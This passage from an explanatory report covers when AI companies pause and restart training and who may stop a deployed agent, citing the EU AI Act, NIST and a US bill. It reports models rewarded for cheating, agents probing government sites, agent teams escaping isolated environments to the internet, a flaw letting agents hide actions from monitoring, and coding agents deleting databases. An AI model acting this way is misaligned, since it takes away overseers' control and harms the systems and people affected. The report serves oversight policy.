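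Earlier in the year, Anthropic had applied a restart rule much more specific than a promise to resume when things were safer. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding a model for cheating, and each flagged task had to be repaired and pass a new review before returning to use.

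Anthropic suspects that the freeze may have prevented worse incidents, but that the flaws it missed contributed to the ones reported in July. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its audits before release gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour. Like OpenAI, it has since added tests based on the incidents, including a task with no permitted solution. A model or task can therefore meet a restart condition and still have flaws that the checks don't cover.

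OpenAI ended its September training pause on 1 October and announced the restart about three weeks later, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's figure of 11 days, counted from 20 September, when the company stopped the affected run. OpenAI decided later to stop its other work and announced this on 25 September, so the broader pause lasted between 6 and 11 days.

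Reports also differ on why OpenAI paused training and what it required before resuming. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, connects the pause with incidents on government websites that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. In that report, OpenAI promises to resume only when it is "confident that we have additional safeguards". According to the incident report quoted by Business Standard, OpenAI paused because of the training run and had to confirm that the gap was closed and carry out more attack tests before resuming. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the particular model involved.

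To meet this condition, OpenAI had to show that the gap was closed and run more attack tests, but the tests did not have to produce any particular result. They revealed serious problems, with teams of AI agents escaping their isolated environments, moving between systems and reaching the live internet. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before restarting, and it reported a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, to its maintainers. It concluded that agents had no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitoring. That conclusion doesn't establish how many difficult routes remain or how many would be acceptable.

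Outsiders have confirmed little of this. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affect the safeguards it uses in practice, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. One later improvement addresses the failed stop of 20 September more directly. If OpenAI's new stop control fails, the system blocks all requests to the models until somebody restores it, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

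A company can also set a date for resuming instead of requiring a test. Anthropic partly did this in November. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that the company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. A date makes planning easier and prevents a pause from continuing indefinitely. But if work resumes by default on that date, anyone who wants a longer pause has to argue for it, probably against colleagues who have been waiting to resume. The shop would do better to use its date as a deadline for deciding whether to resume, and to keep payments off unless the agent has passed its tests.

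### Who may stop an agent, and who must

A deployer can let many people stop an agent but only a few restart it. For example, any clerk in a shop might be allowed to suspend the agent's payments. A mistaken stop would create an hour or two of extra work, while a real fault could cost thousands of pounds before the manager hears of it. A restart can usually wait for evidence, so one named person should decide on it. Clerks will suspend payments only if they know nobody will blame them for a false alarm.

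In the EU, some deployers will have a legal duty to stop using a system. Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act (2024) applies to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who receives public benefits. If a deployer has reason to think that using such a system according to its instructions may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay and "shall suspend the use of that system". Article 14 adds the technical requirement that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to make it "come to a halt in a safe state".

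These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Many agents will remain outside Article 26(5) even then. An agent that only pays refunds on kitchenware is not a high-risk system, and coding agents like those that deleted the databases at Replit and PocketOS generally aren't either. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, so this duty would not have required the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. Article 26(5) requires a suspension from the deployers it covers but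 sets no test for ending it.

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, covers a wider range of systems, including all types of agent. Where a system poses unacceptable risks, for example because severe harm is already occurring, NIST advises that development and deployment should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". It also recommends assigning responsibility in advance for deactivating systems that don't perform as intended. But the framework is voluntary, and each organisation decides which risks are unacceptable and when they are managed well enough to resume.

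The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models, according to a news report published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. As described there, the bill does not set out when a company must use that ability. It is aimed at companies that make models, so it would probably not apply to a business that only uses one.

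The shop can fill some of these gaps by contract. It could require its supplier to report any serious fault within a day, suspend a faulty version on request, and keep that version's logs until the investigation is over.
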